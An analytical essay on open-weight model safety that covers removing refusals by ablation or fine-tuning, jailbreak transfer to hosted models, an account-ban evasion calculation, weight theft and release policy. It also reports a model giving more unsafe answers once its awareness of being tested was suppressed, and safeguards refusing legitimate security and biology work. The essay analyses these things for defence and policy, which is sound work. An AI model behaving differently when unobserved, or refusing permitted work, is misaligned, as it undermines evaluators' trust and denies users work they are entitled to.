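Che and colleagues compared tampering and prompting on the same model. Applying their result to a hosted model requires the further assumption that its refusals work like those of the open-weight model, which they did not test. A provider can avoid this assumption by tampering with its own model, since it has the weights. Anthropic has done something similar with Claude 4.5. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) report in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that the model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but gave more after Anthropic changed its activations to suppress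 its awareness that it was being tested.

### Where the comparison with buildings fails

Engineers test a beam with a larger load than it will carry, because a beam that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 10. A failed test shows much less, because a beam that breaks at 50 tonnes may still be strong enough to hold 10.

Every unlearned model that Che and colleagues tested failed to some degree, and even the most resistant regained at least 8 percentage points under some attack. So for current models, tampering tests can't provide the reassurance that makes load testing valuable. They can still measure the degree of failure, but this is useful only as far as the correlations hold.

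Someone with a model's weights can also send it prompts, so the worst they can do is at least as bad as the worst a user can do. But any single tampering attack may be less effective than some prompts. Tampering and prompting test a model in different ways, so a tampering test doesn't necessarily show how the model will respond to prompts. The multi-turn attack that fine-tuning failed to exceed may be an example.

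### The argument that some prompt will work too

One view is that if tampering easily removes a model's refusals, its refusal mechanism is weak. If deleting a single direction makes the model comply, it has no second mechanism that would decline the request, and a prompt that weakens the same direction should also make it comply. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal mostly intact. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, which is also consistent with this view.

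If hosted models had a sturdier kind of refusal, prompt attacks should work much less often on them than on open-weight models. *SoK* (2025), a survey that also ran its own tests, tried the same 16 attacks on both groups under common conditions, with no added defences. The attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases on hosted models and 36.8% on open-weight ones. In 20.4% of cases on hosted models and 21.2% on open-weight ones, the attack produced a harmful answer to a request that the model had previously refused.

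The similarity of the last two figures is a little misleading. The survey's numbers imply that the open-weight models answered about 36% of the plain requests with no attack at all, and the hosted models about 10%. The attacks therefore had fewer refusals to break in the open-weight models, and they broke about 33% of them, compared with 23% for the hosted models. Hosted models were sturdier, but not by enough to suggest that their refusals work differently. (Some of the advantage may come from filters that their providers run and outside researchers can't switch off.)

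### The argument that prompts can't reach the same states

Mishra and colleagues argue that success with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, does not imply that some prompt would also work. They reason that a model accepts a limited number of prompts, each of which produces its own activations. Prompts can therefore produce only isolated points in a continuous space of activations, and almost all of that space lies between them.

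Let $\theta$ be the weights and $v$ the added vector. Let $\tilde h$ be the activation for the steered prompt just before $v$ is added, and $h'$ the activation for some other prompt with no steering. The two prompts match exactly when

$$g(\theta,v)=\big\lVert h'(\theta)-\big(\tilde h(\theta)+v\big)\big\rVert^2=0$$

This $g$ is a very smooth function of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random choice has probability zero of hitting. It isn't zero everywhere, because at $v=0$ it compares the activations of two different prompts, which are almost never equal. The probability of a match is therefore zero for each prompt, and so also for all prompts together. Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to trained models and to vectors computed as the difference between two averages, like the refusal direction. Even a vector chosen to produce a match at one token will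 almost surely not produce one at the next.

They also looked for matching prompts on three open-weight models and found none. The nearest prompt they could build from the steered activations reproduced neither the activations nor the steered answers.

The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but an attacker doesn't need a prompt that exactly matches the effect of steering. Suppose a model's prompts can produce only whole numbers, and it refuses whenever the number is above 5. A harmful request produces 8. Steering subtracts 4.3 and gives 3.7, which no prompt can produce. But a reworded request that produces 4 also gets an answer, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Successful jailbreaks show that prompts can often get close enough.

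Mishra and colleagues' practical conclusion is more modest than the theorem and better supported. They conclude that a developer who learns that steering works still has to test prompts separately. The biology table above gives more direct evidence for this. Tampering raised the circuit-broken model's score from 26% to 66%, while the best of five prompt attacks raised it only to 28%. A different prompt might have done better, and the test concerned suppressed knowledge instead of refusals, but this model was clearly vulnerable to tampering and resistant to the prompts that researchers tried.

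Tests on open weights support only limited conclusions about models behind an API. Easy tampering shows that little else stops a model from complying once its refusal is removed, while the difficulty of a jailbreak depends on how hard it is to get past the refusal with text alone. Developers can make jailbreaks harder without making the weights any harder to edit, as Mazeika and colleagues did in 2024 when they trained a model against optimised suffixes. A hosted model is therefore not necessarily weak because someone abliterated an open one in an afternoon. Users can't reach a hosted model's activations, but they may still be able to get past its refusals with prompts.

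### Open weights as a place to practise

A jailbreak developed on an open-weight model can also work on a hosted one, which is called transfer. Zou and colleagues transferred jailbreaks this way in 2023, with high success against GPT-3.5 and very little against Claude 2.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to explain the difference. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They measured the similarity of each pair of models by checking whether their activations placed the same harmless prompts close together. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was a good guide to whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so a difference in activations does not guarantee safety.

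Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. In principle, an attacker could imitate a hosted model the same way, since harmless questions give a provider little reason for suspicion. But the original models in these experiments were open-weight, with at most 27 billion weights and no classifiers in front of them.

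The risk is more direct for a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it as a hosted service. Its customers can only send prompts, but anyone can download the parent model. In *One Leak Away* (2025), researchers attacked several fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2 7B. Prompts developed using the parent's weights consistently succeeded, while ordinary black-box methods almost never did.

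*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes from such results that openness may reduce the safety of all models, including closed ones. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that flaws are harder to find with access only to a hosted model, because its provider can monitor the search.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a search for a jailbreak on a hosted model takes 1,000 tries, and each try has a 2% chance of making the provider close the account. The attacker can expect to lose about 20 accounts. If the attacker instead searches on a similar open-weight model and sends only the 20 most promising prompts to the hosted one, the expected loss is 0.4 accounts, and there is a 67% chance of losing none. Transfer can therefore be useful even when it is unreliable, because the provider can't see the search on the open-weight model.

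### What the provider adds, and what deep access gives back

Tests on open weights can measure only one of a hosted model's safeguards, its refusal training. Deleting a refusal direction from a downloaded model gives no information about the provider's classifiers, monitoring, account bans and patches, which also protect the hosted model.

According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company says it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model would probably never have known about such use.

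These measures can block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, safeguards on Anthropic's models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. Monitoring can also miss a user who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Deep API access gives attackers some of the advantages of holding the weights. Where a provider still allows prefilling, which Anthropic has withdrawn, results from open-weight models apply almost directly because the attack is the same. Results on fine-tuning open-weight models are also relevant where a provider offers a fine-tuning service. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes an attack by customers who control only the training examples they upload. It succeeded more than 96%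 of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4 series, now several generations old, without making the models worse at ordinary tasks. It got past data filters, training meant to counteract harmful examples, and a safety audit of the fine-tuned model. AISI warns that interfaces without some of the usual safeguards create similar vulnerabilities that are hard to fix.

### If someone steals the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes everything the provider adds and is in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model. In the safety margin formula, the cost $F$ of finding an attack is then almost entirely the cost of the theft, so the margin depends mainly on the provider's security.

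Suppose, using invented figures, that stealing a model costs $10 million and removing its refusals costs another $2,000. A government that steals the model and keeps it to itself pays about $10 million. If the thief posts the model and 10,000 people use it, the average cost falls to about $1,000 per user, and the people who download it pay none of that.

Bengio and colleagues describe leading models as attractive targets for theft because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Companies could make some security improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have.

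A stolen model may be more dangerous than an open-weight model of the same ability, because a developer that relies on classifiers has less reason to filter its training data. OpenAI, for example, did not apply the same biological data filtering to its hosted o4-mini as it did to gpt-oss.

How much a thief gains also depends on how soon an equally capable model becomes available for download. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading hosted models are worthwhile even though the same abilities will later spread, because the delay gives governments and companies time to prepare. A theft would shorten that time.

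## The argument that refusal training gives no margin against a weight holder

A common argument holds that refusal training adds almost nothing to the costs of a determined attacker who holds a model's weights, whether by theft or by download. It has four premises:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
2. The edited model keeps its abilities.
3. One person's edit serves everyone.
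4. The developer can't patch or monitor a model after publishing its weights.

Each premise affects a term in the safety margin formula, $M = F/m + u/q - c_0$. Removing refusals is cheap, so the cost of the attack, $F$, is low. The attack is shared, so the number of people who use it, $m$, is large, and it keeps growing because there are no patches. Users don't have to replace closed accounts, so each user's cost $u$ is about the same as $c_0$, the cost of using the model without safeguards. If the edit leaves the model's abilities intact, the answer quality $q$ is close to 1, and the margin is close to zero.

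Some people who publish open-weight models accept most of this argument. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, that a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and that one copy with it removed can reach many users.

The argument applies only to determined attackers, and it does not by itself show that developers should keep their weights private. That conclusion would also require showing what a model can do and what attackers could not do without it.

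### The price of removing refusals

The earlier estimate for editing a model with 70 billion weights was under $5 in computing. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that researchers used fine-tuning to cut the refusal rate of a model that size to about 1% for less than $200, on a single graphics card. The article also reports that targeted removal has worked on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

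The edit also takes less work and expertise than it used to. Free software now automates it and can finish in a few minutes, NPR reported in May 2026 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News). Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. He presumably meant small models, since a $400 laptop could not hold a trillion weights.

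Some recent models hardly need editing to remove refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two leading open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and found its work "largely unimpeded by safeguards". One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal.

This premise is weakest for the newest and largest models. Young found that some recent releases kept more of their refusals after a limited search for the best edit. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that nobody outside the companies knows whether the latest frontier-scale releases resist having their refusals removed, and that no major laboratory that publishes weights has answered the question. It estimates that a competent team could settle it in a few weeks.

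### What the edited model can still do

The argument assumes that an edited model keeps its abilities. This is approximately true of the models researchers have measured, and the main gap in the evidence concerns long harmful tasks.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a related quantity, the safety gap, as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The gap is what an attacker gains by removing the safeguards, whereas the margin is the resources needed to remove them. A weak model can have a gap near zero even if its refusals can be removed in minutes, because it has few dangerous capabilities to begin with. A large gap with a small margin is the worrying combination. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap widens as models grow, and they advise developers to estimate it before deciding how large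 a model to train.

### Copies, downloads and a paid service

NPR reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. They outnumbered models with safeguards removed by other methods, according to the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a research group at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

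A tenfold rise in listings may not reflect a tenfold rise in use, since one person can upload many versions of the same edit. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, also looked at downloads. It examined 8,608 Hugging Face repositories whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened the model's safeguards. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models with other purposes. The busiest 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of the downloads. More than half of the repositories used a file format suited to consumer hardware.

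Sokhansanj also tested some of the models. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of unsafe requests, and modified ones with an average of 74.1%. Modified models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion.

The concentration of downloads supports the premise that many people use models edited by a few. The number of users is harder to estimate because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download the same model several times, and a company may download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers.

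At the end of August 2026, a startup in Palo Alto launched a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with its weights edited to remove refusals, as Gizmodo reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Customers can use it through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report, so they don't need hardware to run the model or knowledge of how the edit works. The company says the edit leaves the model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged, but it has a commercial interest in that claim, and Fafuła's finding that edited models became more optimistic gives some reason to doubt it.

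The company offers the service for security testing. Its co-founder says defenders need to model attackers to move quickly. Some security firms agree, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Gizmodo notes customers had complained about Claude Fable 5 refusing harmless questions on biology and cybersecurity, so the startup also appeals to people with no harmful purpose.

A paid service is easier to police than a download because its operator can see what customers ask, close accounts and comply with a court order. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, which suggests an operator can keep or restore some limits. SC Media reports that the company leaves further moderation to its customers and has not set up robust identity checks. Attackers who fear exposure would still prefer a private copy.

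The argument depends more on sharing than on cheap removal, because even an expensive edit costs little per user when many people share it, as in the earlier worked example. Training that makes refusals harder to remove can still deter or delay whoever would make the edit.

### Updates, licences and watermarks

Few people dispute that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, because an attacker has no reason to install updates.

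Licences do little to restore that control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Developers can also embed signals in a model that help trace modified copies or identify the text those copies generate. Tse and colleagues say that attackers can defeat these methods with some effort, and that the methods mainly help with attribution afterwards.

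Hosting sites have more power, because they can take down models whose refusals have been removed. The developer of one program that removes refusals told NPR he is working to keep it available if sites like Hugging Face take such models down. Companies that run open-weight models for customers can also monitor their service. These options restore some control over people who rely on a website or service, but none over someone who already has the model file.

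### Two ways in which refusal training still helps

An obstacle counts as a margin from refusal training only if a weight holder would not face it had the developer released the same model without that training. Two of the common objections to the argument identify obstacles that meet this condition.

First, the edit that removes refusals may damage the model. An attacker would have no reason to edit a model that had never learned to refuse, so any damage counts toward the margin that refusal training gives. *Guardrails Under Test* describes removal at frontier scale as uncertain and often harmful to performance. The earlier estimates of cents to a few dollars per person come from smaller models and may not carry over to models with a trillion weights or more, but the margin is probably still small once someone has found an edit that works well.

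The other objection, that refusals stop casual and impulsive users, is much stronger. The formula counts only money, so it leaves this out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask an open-weight model for help with an attack on impulse. The model refuses 80% of them, and 5% of those refused then find a stripped copy. In total, 240 people get help instead of 1,000. If half of those refused found a copy, 600 would get help. The copy costs the same in both cases, but the benefit of refusal training depends on how many people give up.

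Real models refuse less reliably than in this example. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The group sent each request once, with no attempt at a jailbreak, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of cases, they warned about the danger and then gave the content anyway. They complied with 17% of requests that stated an openly harmful purpose, and with 42% when the same requests were framed as research. Two models with no safety training left complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

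The difference between those two models and the rest shows that refusals do stop many plain requests. They may also interrupt a conversation that would otherwise encourage someone. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the Nebraska research centre, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm. He said he worries most about the effect on a person with no other social contact.

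Refusal training also protects products that other companies build on open-weight models. The company holds the weights, but its customers can only send prompts. If the company leaves the refusals in place, its customers face the same obstacle as users of any hosted model.

None of this refutes the argument, which is about determined attackers, but it does limit what the argument implies, because many people who might cause harm aren't determined. They face a lower barrier now that a website offers a stripped model with nothing to install, although they still have to know it exists.

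### Obstacles that would exist without refusal training

Running the largest models is expensive. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored as compactly as those of gpt-oss-120b, would take up nearly 1,500 gigabytes. That would fill about 19 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, before any working memory. The expense limits who can remove refusals from such a model, but Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can do it and re-release the modified model for ordinary users.

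The price for each user can be low when many people share the hardware. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A service that offers a stripped copy may charge more. *Guardrails Under Test* calls the size of a model "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". An edited model costs as much to run as the original, so the cost of running the model is part of both $u$ and $c_0$ in the formula. It cancels out and isn't a margin from refusal training.

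A model may also lack dangerous knowledge, as gpt-oss seemed to in OpenAI's worst-case tests. If the knowledge is missing because the developer filtered the pretraining data, the filtering can give a margin. If it is missing because the model isn't capable enough, the protection lasts only until a more capable one appears. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that general ability brings dangerous knowledge with it, because a system that reasons like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives.

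Harm has other bottlenecks, including materials, practical skill and willingness to act. The evidence that models help with some of them is fairly strong. In an AISI study, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering viruses if they used frontier models than if they had only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. Carrying out a protocol requires much more than writing a feasible one.

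Terrorists may also be slow to adopt new tools. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts an earlier argument that they have favoured accessible, cheap and simple technology, but draws the opposite conclusion, because a stripped model on private hardware is all three and leaves no account or log. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The article doesn't claim that the AI caused those deaths, and the count isn't specific to stripped models. These bottlenecks limit what an attacker can do with any model, whether or not it refuses.

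The last objection is that a model's misuse risk should be judged against what people can already get without it. Tse and colleagues write that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, and that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically. Tech Against Terrorism did so in its pilot. For each request, automated agents searched the web for what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graders judged whether the model's answer went further. Around a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. Fifteen of the 27 models exceeded public information at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, though this is a low bar because the pilot averaged about 90 answers per model.

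A search engine is also a weak baseline for measuring added risk once stripped models are in circulation. If an attacker can already download a stripped model of the same ability, removing the refusals from a new one gains them little, and its refusal training protects little. A model that is more capable than anything already available adds the most risk. Tse and colleagues warn that each release raises the baseline for the next, so every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

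### The period for adaptation

Attackers can get only the abilities an open-weight model has, so its lag behind the best closed models gives defenders what AISI calls a "preparation time". Defenders with access to the most capable closed systems can use this time to find and fix weaknesses.

The lag has shortened. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In December 2025, AISI estimated the lag at four to eight months overall. Its July 2026 tests found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in most of 2025.

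| What AISI compared | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index of general benchmarks, 2025 | Best open models | Best closed models | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed, 2025 | Best open models | Best closed models | Up to 8 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks, 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
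| 32-step attack on a simulated network, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI suggests that the general figures may arise because developers of open models train harder for well-known benchmarks, or because their models struggle more with long tasks. It treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has fewer such simulations. The simulated networks also lack active defenders.

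The four-month figure may not be a reliable forecast. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will make similar jumps. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

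Refusal training in the open model does little to lengthen this period. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed the refusals from large open-weight models within days of release. If it takes three days, the refusals add about 2.5% to a four-month window. Most of the delay comes from the time other developers need to catch up and from the safeguards that keep attackers from using the closed models in the meantime. Those safeguards are also imperfect, since AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks in hours.

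Whether a few months is enough depends on the danger. Companies can patch software in that time if they know what to patch. Measures such as checking orders of synthetic DNA, which Tse and colleagues count as part of a society's resilience, need agreement among suppliers and governments and are likely to take much longer.

### Positions on releasing weights

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to end open releases. Companies and governments use open-weight models to keep data private, adapt models to local languages and avoid depending on a few providers. *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a University of Waterloo release about the TAMPERBENCH study, quotes Rambhatla, one of the researchers, calling such models "essential to AI research and accountability". The developer of refusal-removal software who spoke to NPR objects to a small group of companies deciding what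 is acceptable, and thinks that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would entrench their power.

Gomes argues that restricting weights is misdirected because customers can also use fine-tuning services to undo a hosted model's refusals. He adds that restriction could push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unsupervised use. As evidence, he cites an American case in which a network had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted processors, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

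The point about fine-tuning services is correct about the flaw, but it is weaker evidence about the margin because the customer never receives a file to pass on. The evidence on displacement comes from chips and office software, so it only suggests what would happen if governments restricted model weights.

Gomes's criticism of existing rules is stronger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes responsible for it only if the modification is significant. Removing refusals takes almost no computing, so the most dangerous modifications fall below the threshold. Gomes proposes moving control to the hardware, using chips that can verify and log what they run, with support from an international body. He acknowledges that older chips are a problem.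 Logging training runs would also miss refusal-direction ablation, which requires no training.

Özcan and colleagues favour graduated access, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. They note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because no common standard exists. For graduated access to work, the major developers would have to follow the same rules.

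GLM-5.3 was an early trial of this approach. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then opened wider access and an API, and published the full weights last. The commercial version with its refusals removed appeared within weeks of the release. Staging the release gave defenders a head start but could not preserve the refusals once the weights were public. If a model would be too dangerous without its refusals, its developer would have to stop at an earlier stage. Tse and colleagues allow for this with options such as limiting access to approved researchers.

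A third position is to publish weights after filtering the training data and testing how the model behaves under tampering. Tse and colleagues recommend both. They also say developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it. Under that standard, an open-weight model would cross a danger threshold at a lower level of released capability than a hosted model would. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends that developers measure resistance to abliteration before release.

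Tests of whether refusals resist removal would currently show that most models' refusals can be removed. This result is useful mainly because it gives developers reason to disregard refusals when deciding whether to release a model's weights. The decision then depends on how dangerous the model is without refusals, compared with what attackers already have. Testing that danger can justify a release, as OpenAI's test did for gpt-oss, or prevent one.

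The article also calls for extending legal obligations to companies that run models for customers. The United States had no such rule when the Palo Alto startup launched its model. Gizmodo reported that the federal government's pre-release checks were voluntary and exempted open-source models. An obligation on hosting companies could require a service like the startup's to check identities or monitor use, but it would not cover people who run a stripped model on their own machines.
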